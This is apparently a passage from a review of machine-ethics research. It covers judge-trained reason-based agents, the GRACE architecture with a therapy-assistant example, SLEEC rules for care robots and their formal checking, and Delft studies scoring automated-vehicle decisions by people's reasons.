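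Even with a programmed judge, the robot and the judge differed on what the rules required. The judge was programmed to keep the robot off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the robot had learned only not to push anyone in. If two people were in the water, the judge required the robot to start with the one who had fallen in first, but the robot went to the nearest. Dargasz traced both differences to the rewards she had used to train the networks, because she had written those rewards independently of the judge's rules. In such cases the judge kept sending corrections, which the robot disregarded because it already had the rule in question. A human judge would be exasperated if she told the robot that it should have stayed off the bridge because a man was on it and the robot disregarded her.

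### The comparison with a reward-trained agent

In the main test, one person crosses the bridge and another walks along the far shore and may fall in. Dargasz ran the trained robot through 1,000 episodes and counted deliveries, rescues and people pushed off the bridge. For comparison, she trained a second agent by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives a system separate rewards for several goals. She used a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that adds the rewards together and gives the moral ones enough weight that the best policy always puts them first. She set the weight at 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 she reported as the minimum for this whole world.

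| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based robot | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The difference in rescues is less important than it looks, since both agents rescued people in every episode where someone was in the water. The reward-trained agent had learned where the person on the shore would fall in, so it went there and waited. The reason-based agent had no reason to go until somebody was in the water, and it often delivered its parcel before then, which ended the episode.

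A more serious problem is that the robot pushed 44 people off the bridge. It detected a conflict between its two rules in 44 episodes, so it pushed people only where its theory required it. But it didn't need to push anyone, because Dargasz had set up the world so that the robot could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. The reward-trained agent learned this because it lost a whole point for a push and almost nothing for waiting one step.

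The reason-based robot found a conflict because of how Dargasz defined a rescue. Its rescue network picks the next step that gets the person out of the water fastest, and the robot counts any other step as a failure to rescue. If a rescue had meant reaching the person in time, waiting one step would have satisfied both rules, and the priority between them would not have mattered. The judge's ranking may therefore have been reasonable for real dilemmas, but the robot applied it to cases that were not dilemmas.

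Dargasz also tested the robot with outcomes that depended on chance. A collision on the bridge now pushed the other person into the water only half the time, and a person in the water might drown at any step. She started each of 1,000 episodes in the hard case, with the robot next to a person on the bridge and someone else in the water.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
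|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

In the last row, the robot pushed more people into the river than it rescued. Dargasz argued that its reasoning was still sound, because the judge who had taught it the priority did not know these probabilities. That defends the judge's original advice, but not keeping to it once the results are known. She conceded that the last row might provoke more resentment of the priority, and that the judge should take such results into account where the probabilities reflect the real world. She left open how large a change in the odds should reverse a priority.

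She could not run the reward-trained agent in this test, because the method for calculating its weight works only when every action has one possible result. It is therefore unclear whether that agent would have done better.

### Learned reasons in a changed world

The reason-based robot did better when Dargasz changed the world after training. She trained both agents in a world where people fell in from the far shore, then moved the dangerous spot to the right-hand of two bridges. Both agents did badly after the move. The robot made 99 rescues in 396 episodes with someone in the water, and the reward-trained agent made 61 in 791. The robot's reason theory was still correct and it recognised that it had to rescue someone, but its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. Dargasz replaced only that network, and the robot then made 417 rescues in 396 such episodes. For the reward-trained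 agent, she had to calculate a new weight and repeat the whole training.

In another pair of worlds, a person stood permanently on one of two bridges, and Dargasz moved them from the left bridge to the right. The robot kept using the right bridge and pushed people off it 438 times in 1,000 episodes. It detected no conflict because the network that predicted pushes had learned to predict them only on the left bridge. When Dargasz retrained that network, the pushing stopped, but the robot delivered only 586 parcels because it kept trying to take a route now closed to it. Its deliveries recovered fully after she also retrained the delivery network. Before retraining, the reward-trained agent pushed 195 people and delivered 477 parcels in the changed world.

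These tests support Dargasz's claim that keeping the reasons separate from the skills needed to act on them is useful, because an engineer can repair one without disturbing the other. But she acknowledged that networks trained on a wider variety of worlds might have coped with such changes without any repair, and that it can be hard to tell which networks need retraining. The results also show that a correct theory is not enough on its own, since the robot had the right rule about people on bridges all along but failed to recognise which steps would break it in the new world.

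Dargasz also questioned an assumption built into both agents, that every moral reason comes before the delivery. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could go straight to the person or take a slightly longer route and deliver the parcel on the way. Because of the assumption, both agents went straight to the person, but Dargasz thought the detour was probably permissible. Since a reason theory contains only moral reasons, the judge cannot teach the robot that a short delay is acceptable for the sake of its work.

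### A therapy assistant that learns when to report

The group has since extended the approach from simulated robots to agents of almost any design, including language models. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) criticise designs in which a single opaque policy makes both moral and practical decisions, because nobody can see or challenge the considerations behind a decision. Their architecture, GRACE, has a moral module that uses a reason theory to determine which kinds of action are permitted. The original agent then chooses among these, and a guard blocks anything else.

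The rules in GRACE contain blanks to be filled in for each case. One rule, for example, requires the agent to follow any wish X that a patient has expressed. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model, and they stress that they are not recommending the use of AI in therapy. The assistant starts with two rules:

- Privacy rule: X is sensitive information → protect X
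- Wish rule: the patient has expressed the wish X → follow X

The wish rule has priority, so a patient who wants her sister to know where she is can have the assistant tell her.

In the first scenario, a patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, which triggers the privacy rule, and he has expressed no wish. The assistant is therefore required to protect the location. It cannot alert the emergency services effectively without disclosing where he is, so it does nothing. (It could have kept talking to him, which the privacy rule does not forbid, but the example leaves this out.) The judge, whom the paper calls a moral advisor, objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a third rule and ranks it above every rule that was triggered in that case, which here means only the privacy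 rule:

- Harm rule: harm X is foreseeable → report the risk of X

If the patient sends the same message again, the assistant must report the risk. But in the second scenario he also asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules apply. The harm rule outranks the privacy rule, but nobody has ranked it against the wish rule, because the patient had expressed no wish when the judge made the correction.

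| Case | Rules triggered | What the moral module permits |
|---|---|---|
| First message, before the correction | Privacy | Protecting the location |
| First message, after the correction | Privacy, harm | Reporting the risk |
| Message with the request | Privacy, wish, harm | Reporting the risk, or following the request not to intervene |

The original agent has to choose between the two actions the reason theory permits, which are calling for help and leaving the patient alone. In the example it decides to call for help, and the guard checks that the number it is about to dial belongs to an emergency service.

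One more correction would settle the question. If the assistant leaves the patient alone and the judge says it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable, the harm rule will rank above the wish rule too, and reporting will be the only permitted action. If the assistant reports and the judge objects, citing the patient's request, the question will be settled the other way. If the assistant happens to choose what the judge prefers, as in the example, the judge has nothing to correct and the theory doesn't change. GRACE also lets the judge revise the theory directly, so a clinic need not wait for a patient to come to harm, but someone has to notice the gap. The moral module could help by alerting the judge whenever it permits two incompatible actions.

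The wording of the correction also matters. The harm rule covers any foreseeable harm, so ranking it above the wish rule would also require the assistant to report a patient who says he will keep smoking and asks it to tell nobody. A more careful judge would say that the assistant should have reported the risk because the patient was in immediate danger of serious injury. The module would turn this reason into a fourth rule with priority over the other three, leaving the smoker's case undecided until someone considered it.

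Another oddity in the second scenario is that the harm rule defeats the privacy rule even if the assistant decides not to report the harm, because a rule only has to be triggered to defeat another. If the assistant respects the request not to intervene, nothing in the theory requires it to keep the patient's location private. It could still mention the park to somebody who had no need to know. A privacy rule that made an exception only for reports the assistant actually makes would be closer to what the judge had in mind.

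### Who decides when the theory does not

The robot on the bridge chose at random when its theory left two options open. Dargasz defended this with the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. GRACE instead leaves the choice to the original agent, which may estimate how great the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. This is better than choosing at random, and it would have helped on the bridge, where the robot ignored the odds of a successful rescue.

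But it also weakens the case for GRACE. Jahn and colleagues separated moral from practical reasoning so that people could see and challenge the grounds of a decision. When a patient asks the assistant not to intervene, the moral question is whether his request outweighs the danger to him, and the architecture leaves this question to the part whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The agent may also decide according to what best serves its practical goal, which the moral module was supposed to keep in check.

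GRACE handles corrections better than the earlier design. When the judge objects to an action, the moral module compares the objection with what it had permitted. If the module had permitted the action, as it did when the assistant did nothing, the theory is at fault and needs a new rule or priority. If it had not, the theory was right, and the module passes the correction to the agent or the guard. Dargasz's robot disregarded a correction whenever it already had the rule, even if it had misinterpreted what the rule required. GRACE could send the same correction to the part that had misinterpreted the rule.

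So far the approach is mostly a design. Jahn and colleagues cite two small implementations that Dargasz released as code in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They say these show the approach is feasible but report no measurements from either. In the conference proceedings version, they describe a full open-source implementation as still in development. They plan to measure how much performance an agent loses under moral guidance and how reliably it follows its rules in new situations. They also plan studies with human overseers, which would test whether people can give corrections in the form the moral module needs.

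## Care-robot rules built from experts' exceptions

A care robot works in people's homes, where a mistake can do real harm, so a group at the University of York collects objections before anyone uses the robot, instead of waiting for it to make a mistake, as people do with the robot on the bridge. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's process. Lawyers, ethicists, carers, users and engineers draft a rule, look for situations where following it would be wrong, and write each situation into the rule as an exception. These are called SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

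The example robot helps a person at home get dressed and monitors her well-being. It has cameras, a voice, a touch screen and a link to a human support team. It can switch the lights on and off and open or close the curtains.

### From principles to a first rule

The participants begin by choosing high-level principles. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's list of duties and add principles from law, professional codes and cultural sources. Like Ross, they don't rank the principles in advance. For the dressing robot, they chose four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy.

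A robot can't detect autonomy, so in the second stage the participants look for proxies, which are more concrete things that stand in for a principle. The proxies for autonomy are the user's consent and her instructions. Privacy divides into not being seen undressed and having control over personal data.

The participants then match these proxies to the robot's abilities. Voice recognition affects autonomy because it lets the robot hear instructions, and control of the curtains affects privacy. Wherever an ability affects a principle, the participants can draft a rule. One of the first rules is that the robot opens the curtains if the user asks it to.

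### How objections become exceptions

In the third stage, the participants ask which principles the draft rule might endanger. The curtain rule respects the user's autonomy, but people outside may see her if she is undressed. In the fourth stage, they decide which principle matters more in that situation and add an "unless" clause. In the fifth, they record which principles the new rule helps or harms and how severely, then return to the third stage to check whether the exception causes a new problem.

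In this example, a user who hears the robot refuse her request may become very upset, so the participants add a second exception.

| Part of the rule | What the robot does | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | Opens the curtains when the user asks | Respect for her autonomy |
| Unless she is undressed | Keeps them closed and tells her that it can't open them while she is undressed | Her privacy |
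| Unless she is highly distressed | Opens them | Refusing could cause her psychological harm |

Townsend and colleagues judge that the first exception helps privacy but harms autonomy and psychological health, and that the second does the opposite. The robot follows the last exception that applies, so later exceptions take priority over earlier ones. For example, if a user is both undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens her curtains.

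Townsend and colleagues called the process a proof of concept and did not say how many people took part in the example. They also warned that discussion may expose deeper disagreements instead of settling them. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) say that a project should be cancelled, and count it as a good outcome, if the participants can't agree on the rules or the rules need an ability that nobody can build.

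### Checking the rules

A robot with dozens of such rules may find that two of them clash. To let software look for clashes, researchers write the rules in a formal language that stays close to English. The curtain rule with its first exception becomes:

`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, by Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), presents a tool that translates such rules into logic. A solver then searches for a sequence of events that obeys all the rules and includes an event chosen by the tool's user. If that event is something the robot should be able to do and no such sequence exists, the rules are too strict. If the event is something bad and the solver finds a sequence, the rules have a gap.

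They tried the tool on the rules for nine systems, including the dressing robot, a driverless car and a drone that looks for diseased trees. For each kind of problem, the table gives an example and the number of real ones found across the nine systems.

| Problem | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict: in some situation, the robot can't obey every rule | The robot must keep a fallen patient company, but must not do so when it calls for support | 20 |
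| Redundancy: other rules already require the same thing | One rule says to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but two others already have the robot do it within 20 | 8 |
| Excessive restriction: the rules prevent something the robot is for | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it can't stay for half an hour | 2 |
| Gap: the rules allow something bad | The robot may open the curtains while the user is undressed | 38 |

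The formal curtain rule has the gap shown in the last row. When the user is undressed, its exception cancels the duty to open the curtains but doesn't forbid opening them. The original wording forbade this. The tool would report the gap only if someone had listed opening the curtains while the user is undressed as a concern.

The nine systems had 233 rules and 111 exceptions in total, and 39 of the exceptions belonged to the dressing robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. All eight also co-wrote the paper, but they worked separately from the people who built the tool. They accepted 68 of the reported problems as real, according to the results table (the abstract says 62), and dismissed six as false alarms.

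The rule-writers had missed these problems when they reviewed their rules by hand. The most common repair, at 60 per cent, was to add a rule. These results are good evidence that the tool finds real problems, but weaker evidence that it makes people better at fixing them, because Feng and colleagues had no comparison group working without it.

The tool misses conflicts that depend on what words mean. For example, when the battery is low, one rule may require a robot to mute its notifications while another requires it to send the user a warning. People can see the conflict, but the solver treats the two actions as unrelated labels. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used a language model to suggest how actions are related in meaning, and GPT-4 identified these two as incompatible. Because language models also suggest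 false connections, a filter removes suggestions that contradict one another, and the rule-writers check the rest.

Language models can also explain a conflict once a checker has found it. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules. With a language model's explanations and suggested repairs, both groups fixed all four, one in half the time. The groups then swapped cases and worked without the model, and each fixed only two. Practice can't explain the difference, since the groups had the model's help first, but two groups are too few for a firm conclusion. The study also counted a repair as successful if it made the rules consistent, whether or not they still served their purpose.

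Other tools check the robot's design against its rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers program a home-care robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker finds a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot doesn't call for help until after the four-minute deadline.

### When to stop adding exceptions

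A checker can only look for concerns that somebody has listed, so people still have to decide when the list is long enough. The dressing robot's rules refer to 42 conditions the robot can observe, and these can combine in far too many ways for anyone to review them all.

Townsend and colleagues don't think a rule could ever contain all its exceptions. They cite Horty, who doubted that anyone could write such a rule, let alone learn it or reason with it. They would stop revising a rule when it is reasonably obvious that further changes would add nothing relevant, or when further discussion would not increase anyone's confidence in it. In the work with language models, the rule-writers stopped when they judged their rules comprehensive, after one to three rounds. Calinescu and colleagues say the field still needs formal stopping criteria.

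Confidence is a flawed test of when to stop adding exceptions because it depends on who is in the group. A group might be satisfied with the curtain rule until someone who covers her hair in public points out that she wouldn't want strangers to see her without a headscarf, even when she is otherwise dressed. One check would be to show the finished rules to a new group and count the exceptions they add. If they add many, the first group stopped too early.

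Townsend and colleagues compare their stopping point to the "That's it!" clause that the philosopher Richard Holton added to moral arguments, meaning that no other relevant fact would change the conclusion. A person can make that judgement about the case in front of her, but experts who write rules for a robot have to make it about every future case at once.

A robot following SLEEC rules also can't tell when an exception is missing, because a rule applies whenever none of its exceptions does. It treats an unforeseen case as an ordinary one, whereas the robot childminder asks a parent when its record leaves a question open. The experts' choice of default action therefore matters. If a robot calls for help after every fall unless an exception applies, a missing exception may bring an unwanted visit, but if it calls only in listed circumstances, a missing one may leave somebody on the floor.

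Some exceptions are needed only because a condition must be either true or false. A user who is missing only her socks is not fully dressed, but that is not a good reason to keep the curtains closed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be true to a degree. Experts could then avoid writing an exception for socks, but someone would still have to decide how undressed a user must be for the curtains to stay closed.

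### When a rule loses its reason

The home-care robot's rule about falls shows what can go wrong when a rule keeps an exception without the reason for it. If the user is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, but it must not call during that time if she does not assent. The exception is meant to respect her autonomy, and the rule uses her lack of assent as a proxy for that reason.

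But an unconscious person can't assent either, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the user most needs it. She hasn't refused help, so there is no decision of hers to respect. Calinescu and colleagues show how a checker can find this problem and repair it by applying the ban only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking if she is all right and checking for an answer.

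Calinescu and colleagues also found a conflict with the fire rule, which requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute, but the ban lasts until the fourth. They resolved this by shortening the ban to one minute.

This makes the rules consistent but fits the reason for the ban badly. A person's refusal doesn't expire after a minute, but the revised rule lets the robot call emergency support two minutes after she told it not to, even if there is no fire. An exception for fire would have been better, because she refused help with a fall, and a fire may endanger her neighbours too. Elsewhere, Calinescu and colleagues describe the smoke alarm as having higher priority, but the revised rule leaves this out.

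The finished curtain rule has a similar weakness. The experts added the second exception because refusing the request might distress the user, but the exception requires only that she be highly distressed. If she is undressed and upset because her shoulder hurts, the robot will open the curtains on request, even if it has no evidence that keeping them closed would upset her further. The formal language also checks the exceptions at the moment of the request, so distress caused by the robot's refusal would count only if she asked again.

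Without the reasons, the robot also can't tell whether privacy has been outweighed or has stopped mattering. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception for when the lights are off at night. Nobody can see in, so privacy no longer counts against opening the curtains. When the user is distressed, privacy still counts, but preventing harm comes first. In that case, a human carer would probably turn off the lights first to protect the user's privacy as far as possible. The robot can control the lights too, but its rule covers only opening the curtains.

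Another of their rules tells the robot to close the curtains while it dresses the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above, presumably because people in the street can't see in. The exception no longer makes sense if there is a block of flats across the road, but the robot's only information is which floor it is on.

Townsend and colleagues recorded their reasons in a table that shows which principles each exception helps or harms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise describes exceptions as ways to prioritize or limit principles such as privacy in a particular context. But the formal rules have no way to include these principles. The Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar* file, a public set of rules for a driverless car, keeps the experts' later corrections as comments, which an engineer can read but which don't affect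 what the car does.

One remedy would be to write more of the reason into the condition. "Unless someone outside could see her undressed" covers the dark room, the third-floor flat and the neighbours across the road, so the experts would need fewer exceptions and miss fewer cases. But this condition would be much harder for the robot to check, because it would have to work out who might see through a window instead of looking up its floor number.

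## Driving principles drawn from interviews with experts

The York group's experts start from a draft rule and look for exceptions to it, whereas researchers at Delft University of Technology asked experts on automated vehicles open questions about what a car should consider. They sorted the reasons in the answers and drew guidelines from how those reasons ranked. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) focuses on everyday situations in which people's interests conflict, such as passing a slow cyclist. Much of the earlier research on the ethics of driverless cars dealt with unavoidable fatal crashes, which a car will seldom face.

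### The experts and their answers

Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts and interviewed 18 of them, 12 from universities and six from industry. Their fields included motion planning, safety, law, ethics and traffic psychology. According to the paper, they came from seven countries, but its list of participants includes only four countries: seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel.

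The participants worked through an online questionnaire at their own pace while a researcher watched and said little. They first answered questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects matter, and how these might affect the plan.

The researchers then divided the transcripts into single statements. For each statement, they identified what the car should do, the justification, the person whose reason it was, and the level of driving it concerned. For example, "the car should slow down near pedestrians" is a behaviour, and "to keep vulnerable road users safe" is its justification. The levels run from moral norms, through planning a trip and choosing a manoeuvre, down to steering and braking. Where an expert gave no explicit justification, the researchers inferred one from the context. They coded the interviews independently and resolved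 disagreements by discussion, but did not report their initial rate of agreement.

They ended up with thirteen categories of reasons:

| Category | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Other people can predict a car that obeys the law |
| Social legitimacy | Stopping at a red light shows respect for shared norms, even with no hazard in sight |
| Environmental responsibility | Smooth traffic produces fewer emissions |
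| Fairness and equality | Safety features should not be only for those who can pay for them |
| Efficiency | Needless stops hold up traffic |
| User and public acceptance | Passengers who feel unsafe may intervene |
| Cultural adaptation | Customs about who yields vary between regions |
| Safety | A car needs more room when something blocks its view |
| Interaction with people | Slowing down shows pedestrians that the car is yielding |
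| Comfort | Harsh braking can feel like a loss of control |
| Continuous control | The car must watch the road even on quiet stretches |
| Handing over control | A driver needs warning before taking over |
| Driver vigilance | People cannot stay alert for long when they only supervise |

Five of the categories come from a single expert each: environmental responsibility, acceptance and the last three. Some categories also blur the researchers' distinction between behaviour and reasons. For example, watching the road continuously is a behaviour, and the reason for it is that hazards can appear suddenly. The list is useful for identifying what designers might overlook, but it cannot show which reason prevails when two conflict. Suryana and colleagues used a particular case to examine such conflicts.

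### Overtaking a cyclist

The experts watched a short video and read a description of it. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting, and at its current speed it will arrive on time in twenty minutes. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, so the car may not cross into the opposite lane, which is empty for the moment, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

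The experts mentioned reasons that belong to several people:

| Whose reason | For overtaking | For staying behind |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or driver | Arriving on time; the discomfort and strain of following slowly | Avoiding a collision |
| Cyclist | The stress of having a car close behind | Avoiding a collision |
| Drivers behind | Frustration and disrupted traffic | – |
| Lawmakers | – | Respect for the double line, which is there for safety |
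| General public | Lower emissions; trust in cars that drive as people do | – |

Suryana and colleagues asked experts to predict what the people in the video would do next and explain why. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Among those who expected it to overtake, five thought a human driver would take control and pass, usually to save time. Because the experts were predicting behavior, many of the reasons they gave are motives. For example, fear of being late may not justify crossing the line, even though it explains why a driver would take control.

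Some experts also said what the car should do, and the researchers kept these answers separate. Only one expert, who was also the only participant specialising in the law on automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind. In the results, the researchers name six others who thought it should overtake, even across the double line, but in the discussion they describe one of the six as an advocate of strict rule-following.

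The experts who accepted a departure from traffic law did so only if the opposite lane was empty, the manoeuvre put no one at risk, and the car left the cyclist enough room. They also expected a benefit for traffic as a whole, since a car crawling behind a bicycle can cause frustration and risky behaviour further back. One expert pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour, so in Britain the manoeuvre might not break any rule.

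### Three guidelines and what they leave open

Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from these answers. A car must always put safety first. When strictly obeying the law would conflict with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, as long as safety is fully maintained. It should obey the law by default, but carefully limited departures may be justified when a rule conflicts with higher-priority values.

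Giving safety priority does not by itself settle whether the car should overtake, because experts cited safety for both choices. One gave avoiding a risky manoeuvre as a reason to stay behind, while another cited safety as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic and creates risks of its own. Safety is therefore not a factor in the precedent model, where a factor must always favour the same side. A designer would have to split it into separate risks, such as a head-on collision and a rash manoeuvre by an impatient driver behind, and then rank or weigh them.

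It is also unclear what "fully maintained" requires. One expert remarked that a car that had to avoid all risk would never move. In the video, the opposite lane was empty but no safe passing zone was in sight. If that means the car could not see far enough ahead, it should wait under the first guideline. If it means only that there was no legal place to overtake, the guidelines favour going past.

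It is harder to decide where the law ranks. If comfort and efficiency rank above the letter of the law whenever safety is not at stake, a car could drive through a red light at an empty junction to save its passenger thirty seconds. The experts would probably have objected, since one of them gave stopping at a red light with no hazard in sight as an example of integrity. Another accepted breaking the speed limit when keeping to it would increase risk, but said that cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. The experts seem to have thought that the law's priority depends on the rule and on how much is at stake, but the guidelines do not include those circumstances. They don't mention the length of the delay either, although each minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by only half a minute.

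Later in the questionnaire, Suryana and colleagues asked the experts directly whose intentions should matter most and which of three manoeuvres they preferred, but left those answers for future work. The guidelines therefore rest largely on opinions that a minority of the experts volunteered when asked for a prediction.

### The tracking condition

The study takes its theory from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, which can create a "responsibility gap" if they kill someone unlawfully and nobody had enough control to be responsible. They argued that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing, and that having a person present, or even pressing a button, is not enough.

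The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted it from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action only if the process that produced it can respond to reasons. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to go outside. He would stay inside however strong the reason to help was, so he lacks the control that responsibility requires.

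The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program had learned to detect the snow. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To find out whether a system tracks something, one has to ask what it would do if that thing were different.

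The same test applies to the car behind the cyclist. Suppose its program forbids crossing a double line. If a fallen tree blocked its lane instead of a cyclist, the car would wait indefinitely, so it does not respond to the passenger's reasons at all. *CARE-Drive* (2026) turns this test into an experimental method for vision language models, which process both images and text. It reuses the overtaking case and adds human reasons to the model's instructions to measure how they influence its decision.

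Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If a car's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the driver, and the driver overestimates the car, nobody meets this condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whether a system should track the reasons of a user, a designer, a legislator or someone else. A system can also be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad ends. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is to blame. They thought a driverless car would have to obey all traffic rules at all times, and sometimes unwritten conventions too. This implies that the car should stay behind the cyclist. The Delft experts mostly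 concluded the opposite, so the tracking condition does not settle the case until somebody decides which reasons are relevant and how they rank.

### Scoring manoeuvres by people's reasons

The Delft group then tried to make tracking measurable. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, gave a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist a score each, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied):

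- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road. If the car is x metres over the line, the score is e^(−0.2x).
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After t seconds it is e^(−0.2(t − 10)).
- The cyclist's score is a safety score multiplied by a comfort score. Safety falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and comfort falls once it has been that close for more than five seconds.

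When any score drops below 0.7, a supervising program makes the car plan a new route, and the planner may then penalize using the forbidden lane less. In a simulation without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

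The supervisor can detect a problem but cannot choose between solutions. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, added a formula that scores a whole planned manoeuvre, T:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σᵦ αᵢᵦ Fᵢᵦ(T)

Fᵢᵦ is how well the manoeuvre satisfies reason b of person i, averaged over the manoeuvre's duration. αᵢᵦ is the importance that person gives to the reason, and wᵢ is the weight the designer gives to the person. These weights add up to 1. B is a "balance function", which equals 1 when everyone has the same weight and 0 when anyone's weight is 0. In the simulation each person had one reason, so the formula reduces to B(w) × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃).

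The simulated cyclist rode at 5 km/h on a two-lane rural road with 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving strong priority to the cyclist favoured the large gap, while giving it to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

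Suryana and colleagues say that the framework reveals such tensions and does not endorse breaking the law. Even so, the winning manoeuvre is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which safety was non-negotiable and one expert wanted an adequate distance from the cyclist. The cyclist's safety is only one of three quantities in the formula, and enough time saved can outweigh it. The safety score also changes little with distance. With the 8-metre threshold, it is 0.22 when the car passes at half a metre and 0.27 at a metre and a half. The planner prevents collisions separately, but a cyclist would notice a much bigger difference between those two gaps than the scores reflect.

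The policymaker's score is lenient too. A car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.70, just enough to satisfy the supervisor. The group acknowledges that a police officer might see compliance as yes or no.

Under these formulas, the best solution would be for the car to follow the cyclist at a distance of 13 metres, which the simulation did not include. All three scores would stay at 1 throughout the journey, because the driver's impatience counts only within 12 metres and the cyclist's discomfort only within 8. The passenger would still miss the meeting. The driver's score would not reflect this, even though the driver's reason was to arrive on time, because the formula uses close following as a proxy for delay.

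The balance function is supposed to stop designers from ignoring anyone. Its full definition is

B(w) = (1 − r / √Σ(wᵢ*)²) × min(wᵢ / wᵢ*)

where wᵢ* is the ideal weight, here one third, and r is the root-mean-square difference between the actual and ideal weights. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 this gives 0.40. (The paper reports 0.487, which is the result without the division by the square root.) But B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the score of every manoeuvre by the same number and cannot change which one wins. A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 1 per cent, and the car would choose exactly as it would have done without the balance function. If the cyclist's weight is zero, every manoeuvre scores zero and the formula gives no guidance.

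The group calls for principled ways of setting the weights, but there may be no correct weights to find. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that reasons may not always favour a single action, and that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. Perhaps a cyclist's unease and a passenger's punctuality cannot be compared precisely enough to say which matters more. A formula with exact weights will still nearly always favour one action, and the result will look more definite than the reasons behind it.

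### Whether reasons belong to particular people

The scoring formula assigns each reason to one person. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp had already argued in 2022 that assigning reasons this way causes trouble for the tracking condition. He first asked which kind of reason a system should track. Several writers on meaningful human control had included intentions and plans, which are closer to motives. Veluwenkamp argued that systems should track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the condition depend on them. For example, a person with an irresistible addiction acts on a motive, the desire for the drug, but lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Suryana and colleagues adopted his distinction and defined reasons as normative, although their questions about the video also invited answers about motives.

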